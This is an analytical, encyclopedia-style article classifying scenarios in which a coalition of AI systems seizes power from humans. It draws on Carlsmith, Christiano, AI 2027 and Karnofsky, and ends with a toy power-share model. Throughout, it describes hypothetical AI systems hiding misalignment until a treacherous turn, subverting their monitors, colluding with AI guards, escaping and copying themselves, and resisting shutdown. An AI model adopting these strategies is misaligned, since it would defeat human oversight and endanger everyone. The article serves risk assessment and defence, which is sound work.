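# Coordinated multipolar AI takeover: assessing the risk that a coalition of AI systems seizes power

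## Three ways humans could lose control to AI

A coordinated multipolar AI takeover, or coalition takeover, is a hypothetical event in which several AI systems, possibly with human allies and led by an AI, together become stronger than any human-led institution and deliberately seize control. No member of the coalition could do this alone. Human-led institutions are states, alliances, armies, companies and security services in which humans still make the decisive choices, including the AI systems that obey those humans. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which allows for several of them taking over together.

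Writers on AI risk use the term "threat model" for a description of the causal steps by which AI could lead to catastrophe. Two threat models have had far more attention than coordinated multipolar takeover. In single-AI takeover, one system surpasses everyone else and seizes power without help from other AI systems. In gradual loss of control, people lose influence bit by bit as they hand tasks and decisions to machines, and nobody plans the outcome. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Solving the Right Problem*, a literature review under way with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, observes that the field has no consolidated overview of its threat models. The Observatory's call for collaborators on the project, *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment*, adds the personal impression that researchers often talk past each other because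 they have different, unstated threat models in mind.

### Basic terms

An existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's wording, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the standard example. Ord's other examples are a collapse of civilisation without recovery and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) limits the term to humanity, as does most of the literature on AI.

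Disempowered humans could remain numerous and well off but have no say over where civilisation goes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as an existential endpoint only if people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Under this definition, disempowerment that lasted a century and was then reversed would not count.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, for instance by writing and running code, sending messages or spending money, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. A trained model is a file of numbers that is easy to copy, so a company can run thousands of copies, called instances, at the same time. Instances of one model start out with the same dispositions, and different models may also resemble each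 other if they share training data or methods. Because of these similarities, called correlated motives, a fault in one system may be present in many others.

All three scenarios involve the concept of a decisive advantage (called a "decisive strategic advantage" in the literature). Whoever could disempower all humans by trying to has this advantage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes several forms of it, including one that AI systems have only if they act together.

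### Takeover by a single AI

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory summarizes the traditional story as a single AI system improving itself recursively, gaining a decisive strategic advantage and disempowering humanity more or less unilaterally. Bostrom developed this story at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for it since the 2000s, retold it with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

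This scenario begins with a rapid gain in capability. Developers build an AI system that does AI research well enough to improve its own design, and each improvement makes it better at the research. Its capability need not level off near human ability, which is the opening point of *The Problem*, a summary of the case written for policymakers and the public. Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs, which last decades or longer, from fast ones, which last days, hours or even minutes. A fast takeoff leaves one system without rivals, because no other laboratory or government has time to build anything to match it.

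This scenario also requires the system to be misaligned. Developers train a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and quite different goals can produce the same scores. Almost any unintended goal would bring the system into conflict with humans, because money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for nearly everything.

A misaligned system that understands its situation has reason to hide its intentions and behave as its developers wish for as long as they can retrain it or switch it off. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops doing this the treacherous turn. Such concealment makes testing difficult, because an aligned system and a misaligned one that is waiting to act should both behave well under supervision.

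Meanwhile, the system builds up the means to seize power. It might copy itself onto computers outside its developers' control, earn or steal money, break into networks, persuade or pay people to help it, and develop technology that nobody else has. Once it has a decisive advantage, it has no reason to wait, and the seizure may be short. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this sequence with a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it and prepares in secret. In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter points out that Sable becomes dangerous before it has solved its own alignment problem, which is how to build a stronger successor that shares its goals.

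The same problem supports an objection to the first step. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, much as humans do, including those that result from its own self-improvement. If so, runaway improvement is less likely than most accounts assume. The argument is much weaker if developers run the loop, as a reply in the LessWrong thread says they will, than if an AI chooses to start it. An AI like Sable might also be able to take over without the loop.

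This scenario requires one AI system to have a large lead over the others. If capabilities grow more slowly, or spread quickly between laboratories, many AI systems of roughly similar strength will exist before any of them can take over.

### Gradual loss of control

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes that world in *What failure looks like* (2019). He calls the story of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers a stereotype and offers a two-part alternative. He concedes, though, that a fast enough takeoff would make him expect something closer to the stereotype.

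The first part of *What failure looks like* argues that trial and error works well for goals that can be measured over short periods and badly for those that can't. For example, it is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have been helped to find out what is true, and easier to measure reported crimes than crimes prevented. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try enormous numbers of strategies for improving whatever is measured. Society then gets more and more of what is measured. Companies make profits, but increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints, but eventually by suppressing them.

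People notice some of this and correct it for a while by improving the metrics. But the system becomes too complex for humans to reason about, so the corrections also have to be found by trial and error, using a metric of their own. A state that seriously slows this process falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, many people get richer, educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that humans have lost control. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

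Part two adds AI systems that seek influence. Training searches through a vast number of possible ways of thinking and keeps those that perform well. A system that wants influence will also perform well, because that is how it gets trusted with more. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, which suggests it could be common. But training changes systems step by step, and may instil roughly the right goal before a system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Removing influence-seekers later is hard because any test for niceness rewards systems that seem nice, and automated overseers come under the same pressure.

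For a long time these systems seem useful and harmless, apart from isolated failures such as an automated company that disappears with the money. Eventually society reaches a point where it could not recover if much of its automation failed at once. Influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from their position after a catastrophe than from continuing to behave well. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack sets off the first failures, which worsen the disruption and cause more systems to fail. Afterwards humans face capable influence-seeking systems that they can no longer remove. Christiano also describes a version with no visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

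This second part resembles a coalition takeover in that many AI systems turn against humans at about the same time because it serves their interests. However, they have no agreement or common plan, and turn because of a shared change in incentives. The takeover could also be violent. In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman objected that its wording misleads readers into picturing a world without robot armies, when any effective army would by then consist of machines.

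The loss of control also becomes hard to reverse, even if no one attacks. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined humans delegating everything to 100 billion AI workers. Humans would have no other workforce to turn to. The AI collective would also be much more powerful than humans and could stop them if they tried to undo the delegation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument to a case with no hostile AI systems. It argues that large social systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less visibly, because the systems cannot run without them. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs humans to make it and pass it on. If AI does all this better and more cheaply, the systems will no longer depend on people, which removes much of the pressure that kept them roughly in line with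 human interests. This requires no single breakthrough. Losses of human influence in one system also carry over into the others, since money buys political influence and culture shapes what voters ask for.

Rentier states, which live on oil and so depend little on their citizens' labour, are at least a partial precedent for a government that lives on taxes from AI capital. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison, but it wrongly claims that most citizens of its examples, among them Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. Both countries have spent oil money on their citizens for decades while giving them little political power. They illustrate the thesis better than the paper's description of them suggests, because they show that people can be comfortable and still have no leverage.

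The evidence on culture is weaker. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election outcomes, but cites only one work, from 2014, in support. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in people's real use of language models and describes how these small-scale cases could contribute to large-scale disempowerment. If teams of humans and AI produce work that fits human values less well than what humans produce alone, but still win in the market because they are more efficient, important work would drift away from those values even though every participant acts reasonably. This is a conditional argument about a mechanism, and the paper distinguishes individual episodes of disempowerment from the permanent, structural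 loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual accounts for sharing an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that the "gradual" process might take only a few years. He adds that it remains a problem even if developers learn to align every individual system, since humans would still have to keep control of a world in which AI outcompetes them at nearly everything.

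### Takeover by a coalition

On 2 February 2024 Barten published *What Failure Looks Like is not an existential risk* on LessWrong, in response to Christiano's scenario. He argued that if each AI is far from being able to take over, runs only a small part of the world and has its own goals, then failures will come at different times and pull in different directions, and will not add up to an existential catastrophe unless many systems coordinate. He therefore described coordination as a separate threat, in which an AI-led team, possibly including humans, becomes more powerful than the strongest human-led power structure, such as NATO, and deliberately tries to take over because it sees an advantage in doing so. He thought this less likely to end in existential catastrophe than single-AI takeover, but more likely than Christiano's scenario.

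The definition requires a coalition to have both the strength to seize power and the intention to do so. Without the intention, humans stay in charge only because the coalition lets them, and without enough strength, its revolt fails. The members don't need to want the same thing. Humans in the coalition might join for money, out of conviction, or without knowing what they are part of.

Discussions of AI takeover have since come to include this idea alongside the older ones. TakeOverBench, a website that the Existential Risk Observatory and the campaign group PauseAI released in January 2026, tracks AI capabilities against several takeover scenarios and lists takeover by self-improvement separately from takeover by colluding AIs in powerful positions. For the collusion scenario, the required capabilities include long-horizon planning, political strategy and situational awareness (an AI system's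 knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances). The website claims only that such a takeover becomes possible once AI systems have the required capabilities. The post *Safety's second way* still criticizes AI safety for a "monolith fixation", meaning a long habit of treating threats from many agents as secondary.

Barten illustrates this with the fall of Rome. The empire handed more and more of its defence to frontier tribes of doubtful loyalty. This worked for a long time, until coalitions of such tribes invaded the empire under leaders who turned out to be disloyal.

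The comparison fits best on delegation. Rome gained strength from these troops and came to depend on them, while their leaders acquired Roman weapons, training and a close knowledge of how the empire worked. Alaric commanded Gothic soldiers for the emperor Theodosius in 394, sixteen years before he sacked Rome. Odoacer, who deposed the last western emperor in Italy in 476, was an officer in the Roman army there, and his followers came from several peoples.

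The Roman case fits less well on intention. Alaric spent years bargaining for land, supplies and a high command, and sacked Rome when the bargaining failed. He wanted a better position within the empire more than he wanted to rule it. The frontier peoples also fought each other, often on Rome's behalf. In 451, Visigoths fought alongside the Roman general Aetius against Attila, whose army included other Goths. One could conclude from this either that a coalition will eventually form or that defenders can usually find allies among the potential rebels.

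Rome also did not make the Goths and could not read their minds, retrain them or switch them off, whereas AI developers can do at least some of this with their systems. But AI systems can be copies of each other, which no two tribes were, and this may help them coordinate. Barten notes that Europe recovered from Rome's collapse in roughly a thousand years, so it was not an existential catastrophe. An AI takeover could be worse, because the new kings needed peasants to farm and taxpayers to pay for their courts, while a coalition of AI systems with its own factories and power plants might need no humans at all.

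## How to tell which scenario one is looking at

Coalition takeover, single-AI takeover and gradual loss of control can look alike, because in all of them AI systems end up with power that humans used to hold. They differ mostly in what one system could have done alone and what would have happened if the others had not taken part.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith starts from the common claim that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, because they cannot learn from a failure that ends in catastrophe. He ties this first critical try to the first moment when AI systems have a decisive advantage. From then on, humans are safe only if the systems choose not to take over, whereas any earlier attempt would have failed. Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of this advantage.

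An AI agent has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent. Disaster then requires only that this agent tries. Carlsmith thinks people can prevent this situation, and should work to, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no AI system could take over alone. That would be difficult if one system started far ahead, or could gain power very quickly by copying or improving itself.

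A set of AI agents has a collective advantage, which Carlsmith calls a "coordination DSA", if they are able to coordinate on a takeover and would succeed if they did. Disaster requires all of them to try together. He considers this harder to avoid than a unilateral advantage, because the best protection against one powerful AI agent may be other powerful AI agents. Defenders may need a superintelligent AI to stop a superintelligent hacker, and a country facing an automated army may need one of its own. If only Agents B, C and D can hold back Agent A, the four together may be stronger than anything left to oppose them.

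Carlsmith points out that this doesn't follow automatically. The agents might have no unmonitored channel for making a plan. AI tools without goals of their own, or technology whose workings humans can verify, could do some of the protecting. He therefore suggests relying less on AI agents to restrain each other, and making it harder for them to coordinate. He thinks blocking coordination may be an important defence against systems only somewhat above human ability, but it seems difficult to him with highly superintelligent ones.

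The remaining forms involve no coordination. A set of agents has a short-term correlation advantage if they would disempower nearly all humans by all seeking power in harmful ways within a fairly short period. The agents could even be fighting each other. It would be a remarkable coincidence for them all to make this choice at the same instant, but it is more plausible over days or weeks, since a war or natural disaster can change the incentives of many systems at once. Carlsmith considers this advantage even harder to avoid than a collective one, because cutting off communication between the agents does not remove it.

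With a long-term correlation advantage, the agents' separate choices can be much further apart in time and still cause a disaster together. Carlsmith imagines one agent escaping from a laboratory and spreading through server farms in one country, and another agent later doing the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing about the first escape. If the escapes are six months apart, humans may have regained full control before the second. This makes a long-term correlation advantage easier to avoid than a short-term one. But a world with this weakness would be worse off, because even loosely related failures would be enough to cause a disaster.

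Carlsmith admits that the term "decisive strategic advantage" is a stretch for agents that follow no common strategy. He also notes that the ability to take over is a matter of probability. Successive systems may each be more likely to succeed than the last, with no particular day on which one becomes able to take over.

A reader of the post raised a more serious problem. Humans could lose meaningful control before any AI system or group has a decisive advantage, because growing AI capabilities favour arrangements in which humans decide less. None of Carlsmith's four forms captures the early stages of this gradual loss of control. A classification of scenarios therefore has to consider the systems' aims as well as their capabilities.

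### Speed, number, goals and interaction

Takeover scenarios also differ in how suddenly AI capabilities rise, how many systems take over, what goals those systems have and how they interact.

The speed of AI progress is a poor guide to whether a takeover would involve one system or many. A slow rise in capabilities usually suggests many, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, has described a slow rise that ends with a single dominant system. In his scenario, many misaligned systems work throughout the economy, and each has some incentive to behave. Then one of them buys more computing hardware, puts more effort into improving itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat everyone else. The type of scenario therefore depends on the number of systems when humans lose control, which may be quite different from the number a year earlier.

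A system can be misaligned because developers trained it on an objective that rewards the wrong thing (outer misalignment) or because it picked up some other goal during training (inner misalignment). The difference affects how early a system could take over. A system whose goal is for the world to look good to human judges has to be capable enough to fool those judges first. A system with an arbitrary goal only has to make sure that humans cannot take back control, so it could act earlier. The difference may also matter for bargaining, since humans may find it easier to make threats or offers to a system whose goal they understand.

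For coalition takeover, the most important of these variables is how the systems interact. If they have similar goals, or cooperate well, they can pool their resources and take control while each of them is still fairly weak. But AI systems can also cooperate without taking over. In another of Christiano's stories, a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no actual revenue behind it, which harms humans without anyone seizing control.

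### Four questions

These distinctions can be turned into a test with four questions, which are best asked in this order:

1. Could one AI system have taken control without help from other AI systems? If so, this is a single-AI takeover, even if the system found partners to save time.
2. Would the attempt have failed if the systems had not acted together? If so, this may be a coalition takeover. If not, their separate actions were enough.
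3. Did the systems seize control on purpose? If they did not, this is a gradual loss of control. If they did, but each acted for itself, this is an uncoordinated takeover, which corresponds to Carlsmith's two correlation advantages.
4. Who led? If the systems acted together on purpose and no human was in charge of them, this is a coalition takeover. If they were carrying out a human's plan, it is a coup.

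The first question is whether one system could take over alone, because if it could, the behaviour of the others would matter much less. The answer will often be a matter of degree. For example, a system might have a 5% chance of succeeding alone and a 60% chance with allies. Calling this a single-AI takeover would be misleading, because almost all of the danger comes from the alliance.

AI systems can act together without a formal agreement or a conversation beforehand. A system that joins a revolt already under way because it expects to share in the victory is acting together with the others from then on.

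### Published scenarios

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has written two scenarios involving many AI systems, with different outcomes. In his Flash Economy, a breakthrough leads to superintelligence within months, slowly enough for several systems to reach it. Groups of them agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors to avoid fighting. Each system runs a large part of an industry and tries to maximise production and exchange. The first year seems wonderful to humans, many of whom get free housing and food, and the systems influence the news to maintain that impression. By the second year, people depend completely on the machine economy, and its factories are too well defended for anyone to stop them. The systems then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

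Flash Economy is a coalition takeover, but a borderline one. The systems agree to divide the planet among themselves and they manage human opinion, which seems deliberate. However, they make the agreement to avoid fighting each other, and it isn't clear that humans would have kept control without it. A war between superintelligent systems might have been just as bad for humans.

Production Web reaches much the same end more slowly. Companies train AI systems to maximise output, those that hold back lose out to competitors, and production again consumes what humans need to live. No agreement is necessary and no system sets out to take power from humans, so this is a gradual loss of control, even though it ends in extinction.

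AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In the one where the race between America and China continues, Agent-5, an AI system at an American company called OpenBrain, has almost complete autonomy by mid-2028 and has subverted the systems meant to monitor it. DeepCent-2, its weaker Chinese rival, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in its place. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries hand more factories and weapons over to AI.

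In 2029 Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between their goals, though humans believe it will serve America and China. The replacement happens on both sides at once, which makes cheating dangerous. If one side broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran Consensus-1, as well as everything its rival had. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost all humans with biological weapons.

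This ending is better read as a coalition takeover than as a takeover by Agent-5 alone, though the classification depends on when one thinks the takeover happened. A single system carries out the final attack, but humans lost control well before then, and the scenario suggests that December 2027 was probably their last chance to keep it. At that point Agent-5 had no pact with DeepCent-2 and could plausibly have launched a coup, although this would have been risky because humans could probably still have shut it down. One could therefore argue that Agent-5 had effectively won alone and that the pact only settled how to divide the gains. But Agent-5 would have faced a much harder task if DeepCent-2 had opposed it, because DeepCent-2 understood what was going on and had influence over a government with its own army.

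The AI 2027 ending in which America slows down also includes a deal between an American and a Chinese AI. The American AI obeys a committee of company leaders and officials, and the weaker, misaligned Chinese AI agrees to cooperate in return for resources in deep space. This is not a coalition takeover, because humans lead the American side and remain in control afterwards.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which changes some of the assumptions of AI 2027, gives a clearer example of a coalition. Agent-4, a misaligned American system that expects its developers to shut it down, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. It then forms something like a corporate merger with the Chinese system Deep-1, later renamed Deep-2. More than a dozen governments start using Agent-4, which also assists criminal and terrorist groups. Neither system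 can seize power alone at any point, which keeps them loyal to each other.

In one scenario, a coalition of AI systems forms and prepares a takeover, but its members put their chance of success at only 10%, even together. They therefore use the threat of a takeover to bargain with Elara-3, an aligned American system, and settle for three quarters of the universe beyond Earth. Elara-3 reports the negotiations to the White House, which accepts the deal. Most other governments never learn of it.

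| Scenario | Could one system do it alone? | Would it fail without joint action? | Do the systems seize control on purpose? | Who leads? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | Yes | No | Yes | One AI | Single-AI takeover |
| Flash Economy | Unclear | Perhaps | Largely | Several AIs, by agreement | Coalition takeover (borderline) |
| Production Web | No | No | No | Nobody | Gradual loss of control |
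| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | No | No | No | Nobody | Gradual loss of control |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | No | No | Yes, each for itself | Nobody | Uncoordinated takeover |
| AI 2027, race ending | Perhaps, at high risk | Probably | Yes | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, later Consensus-1 | Coalition takeover |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | No | Yes | They prepare to, then settle | Agent-4 and Deep-2 | Attempted coalition takeover |

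### Is part 2 of "What failure looks like" already a deliberate takeover?

People disagree about whether part 2 of Christiano's scenario is an accident or an intentional takeover. Barten's post treated both parts of the scenario as accidents, in which things break but nobody seizes power. A commenter replied that "intentional AI takeover" is a good description of part 2, and that even part 1 is more intentional than Barten implied, since some of the AI systems in it understand what is going on.

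The commenter is right that the influence-seeking systems in part 2 choose to turn on humans to gain power. But this doesn't make part 2 a coalition takeover, because the story doesn't require the systems to communicate. Carlsmith cites the same passage when he discusses how AI systems might seek power at about the same time without coordinating.

The objection is weaker for part 1, whose systems only pursue the targets people gave them. A system can understand that humans are losing control without trying to cause it, much as an employee may know that the company's product is bad for its customers.

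Barten later wrote that Christiano seemed to have more powerful AI systems in mind than he had first assumed. He accepted that such systems could cause human extinction if they all worked together, but thought this unlikely, partly because he expected some to work against the others. For example, if an AI running a factory used up too much oxygen, a journalist AI would have good reason to report it.

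Uncoordinated takeover needs its own category because misclassifying it leads to practical mistakes. Someone who files part 2 under coalition takeover may expect to prevent it by blocking communication between AI systems, which would not be enough. Someone who files it under gradual loss of control may not expect it to end suddenly and violently.

### Thousands of copies of one model

A takeover by thousands of copies of one model could be seen as the work of a coalition or of a single AI. Carlsmith roughly counts instances as one agent if they share a causal history and work towards the same outcomes in the world, whichever instance benefits. This includes copies of the same model, updated versions that keep its goals, and new systems that it trains to share those goals. It excludes systems from different laboratories that happen to want similar things, and copies that each care about what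 happens to themselves. Carlsmith compares this to human clones, where clones of an altruist count as one agent but clones of a selfish person do not, because each looks after itself.

By this rule, the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in AI 2027 are one agent. The copies don't mind being shut down, which happens constantly in their work, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence. Agent-5 has a different design, but it belongs to the same agent because Agent-4 built it to make the world safe for Agent-4. When OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to monitor Agent-5, it is therefore relying on an agent to monitor itself. A common origin is not enough to make two systems one agent. Agent-4 began as a copy of Agent-3, but further training changed Agent-4's goals, and Agent-3 provides some of the evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned.

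Carlsmith's rule requires knowing the systems' goals, which outside observers usually don't. Copies can also diverge. In AI 2027, medium-sized groups within the Agent-4 collective also try to preserve themselves, and such groups could come to compete. A more practical test is whether humans could get some copies to report or resist the others. If so, it makes sense to treat the copies as a coalition that might split. If every copy would protect every other, they are effectively one opponent.

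### Coalitions that act as one

A coalition of different systems can also become so close that it is effectively one actor. Whether a group counts as one actor depends partly on perspective, since the United States is one actor in a treaty negotiation and many millions in an election. The risk depends on whether the members could still bargain with each other, leave or change sides.

The merger of Agent-4 and Deep-1 in the AI Futures Project scenario does not go that far. Hundreds of thousands of instances of both systems work together throughout the Chinese company, so that neither can easily betray the other. But they remain separate parties with separate interests, so someone could in principle have offered one of them a better deal. In the final settlement, Deep-2 gets 50% of space and Agent-4 gets 25%.

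Consensus-1 in the race ending of AI 2027 has no such divisions. It has replaced Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, the two systems that designed it, and it has no rival. It is still reasonable to call the event a coalition takeover, because those two systems gained control by joining forces. But once Consensus-1 replaced them, no one could play them off against each other. Opponents of a coalition that intends to merge therefore have only until the merger to divide it.

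### Coups with obedient AI

Human-led coups are harder to distinguish from a takeover by a coalition of AI systems, because they can involve just as many AI systems. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them, or build systems that are secretly loyal. They could also keep exclusive access to the best AI for designing weapons, hacking and planning.

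One of its illustrations follows a fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised American AI project in the 2030s. He gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into all later systems. Security tests fail to find it. The military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly obey Reeves. He uses robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

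In this case, many AI systems deliberately act together to seize power, as in a coalition takeover, but they carry out Reeves's plan. Power moves from many humans to one, and his AI systems are part of a human-led institution in the sense used here.

To tell whether humans or AI systems are in charge, one should consider what would happen if they wanted different things, since official rank doesn't settle the question. The humans lead if the systems would follow an order that ruined the systems' own prospects, and the AI leads if the systems would ignore the order or find a more convenient human. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the governments that use Agent-4 believe they could shut it down whenever it stopped serving them, and Agent-4 tells them so. But it is using them for its own plan, and it eventually abandons the authoritarian ones.

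Secret loyalties make this difficult to judge from the outside. If AI systems in several government agencies hid the same agenda and all acted on it on the same day, this would look much the same whether they served a chief executive or themselves. Investigators would have to find out who trained the loyalty into them. If AI systems had passed it on through several generations, investigators might have to examine a model that the developer no longer used.

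A coup can also turn into an AI takeover. Forethought considers a plotter who uses AI systems without realising that they are misaligned and only pretending to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems seize power for themselves. If they went along with the plotter from the start as part of their own plan, he was unknowingly helping an AI-led takeover. If they saw an opportunity only later, the event was a coup followed by an AI takeover. A risk estimate should count either case once, as an AI takeover, because AI systems hold power at the end.

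## Could a coalition outmatch human-led institutions?

A coalition that intends to seize control also needs the power to do it, which depends partly on its members' abilities and partly on the positions people have given them. Even a mediocre system that approves payments, runs a port or steers drones could do great damage because people and machines act on its decisions, while an AI that is brilliant at hacking is harmless as long as it stays confined to a test environment.

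AI capability can jump within months, when a developer trains a better model, but AI systems usually gain positions of power more slowly, because thousands of managers, officials and officers each decide what to hand over and can take some of it back. Barten expects AI systems to become able to take over through capability alone before people put them in charge of much of the world, because adoption often lags invention by years or decades. This is his main reason for considering coalition takeover less of a danger than single-AI takeover. AI systems could be put in charge first if progress in capability slowed while adoption continued.

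An AI system can also use either capability or position to gain the other. A system that can hack may steal the passwords of someone in authority, and one that manages a company's budget may buy the computing power to run more copies of itself.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022) that AI systems would not need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. He asks what would happen if they fought humans, leaving aside why they would want to. He assumes that the systems coordinate and that each can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do.

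The argument relies on a model taking far more computing to train than to run. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations to train the model and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. At that rate, the computing used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the model could therefore use the same amount of computing to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, until there were billions of them.

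This count is now mainly of historical interest. Karnofsky took the framework from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated computing needs by comparison with the human brain, and he assumed that the system would arrive around 2036. He also assumed that running it would take about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same training run, the count drops to about 30 million, though Karnofsky notes that using all of her central assumptions together would raise it. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* to imagine 50 million people appearing around 2027, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

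Tens of millions of skilled workers with a common purpose would be formidable, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. Its weak point is the assumption that all the AI systems share a purpose. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, which should create a balance of power. He replies that this wouldn't help if the AI systems had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate, because then only the total strength of AI systems against humans would matter. This is correct if nearly all of them join, but it leaves open what half of them could do together.

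Karnofsky thinks humans would be at risk even with only a few AI systems. If people used only a tiny part of the world's computing power for human-level AI, the rest would be available to any system that escaped. It could copy itself, recruit a few people and rent more servers with the money it earned, while looking like a group of humans running a trading business. He borrows Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." If the copies acted as one agent, this would be a single-AI takeover. Using less AI therefore protects better against a coalition of systems already in powerful positions than against one system that escapes and multiplies.

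### Guards that could change sides

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* by considering defence. If only agents B, C and D can hold back a powerful agent A, people have to give those three the capability and access to do it. The four agents then have a collective advantage over people once they can coordinate.

The argument applies to supervision as well as to the more obvious cases of hacking and war. If nobody can follow what a superintelligent assistant is doing, its owner may need a second superintelligent system to check it, and the checker must be able to see and interrupt the assistant's work. Carlsmith thinks people will likely come to rely on AI agents in this way if AI development continues unabated, and he considers this more likely than any single agent becoming able to take over. He writes that one could even argue that if no single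 superintelligence can take over, this will be because a group of AI agents could.

Some developers already plan to rely on AI for defence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees the need for defences against other AI as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that powerful, aligned AI would be needed to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents in real time, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. His plan works if the defending systems are aligned, but if they have the same hidden fault as the systems they are meant to stop, each new defender strengthens a potential coalition.

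AI agents need not do all of the guarding. Carlsmith's exceptions include AI tools without goals of their own, technology that humans can verify, and work that humans do themselves. Some technologies may also favour defence, so that protecting something takes far fewer resources than attacking it, and a weaker defender could then hold out. In more exotic scenarios, the defenders might include digital emulations of human brains. Carlsmith still finds reliance on AI agents "worryingly hard to avoid".

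How much a guard could help an attack also depends on its permissions. A guard that can only raise an alarm or block a transaction adds little, though it can help the attackers by staying silent. One that can seize accounts, shut down networks or fire weapons gives the attackers those abilities if it changes sides.

### A model of power shares

A simple model can show how these arguments fit together. All of its numbers are illustrations. Suppose one could add up all the power in the world, including weapons, money, computing power and the authority to give orders. Let a be the share that AI systems hold, and j the fraction of this share that joins the coalition. Everyone else resists, including the AI systems that remain loyal. The coalition is then stronger than its opponents if

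j × a > 0.5

If AI systems hold a fifth of all power (a = 0.2), the coalition cannot hold more than half of all power even if every system joins. If they hold 60% (a = 0.6), the coalition needs more than about 83% of their power, because 0.5 / 0.6 is about 0.83.

If a coalition strikes first and the surprise doubles its effective strength, it needs only a third of all power, since twice one third equals the remaining two thirds. At a = 0.6, a j of about 0.56 is then enough. Human allies help by moving power from one side to the other. If a tenth of human power joins, without surprise, the coalition gains 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 of the total, and the j it needs falls from 0.83 to 0.77. With both surprise and these allies, it needs just under half of the power that AI systems hold.

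| Share of all power held by AI systems (a) | Fraction of it that must join (j) | With surprise that doubles the coalition's strength | With a tenth of human power, no surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Cannot win | Cannot win | Cannot win |
| 0.4 | Cannot win | 0.83 | Cannot win |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

In this example, surprise helps much more than allies do. This result depends on the numbers chosen, but it suggests that defenders have a lot to gain from early warning and from systems that keep working after a first strike.

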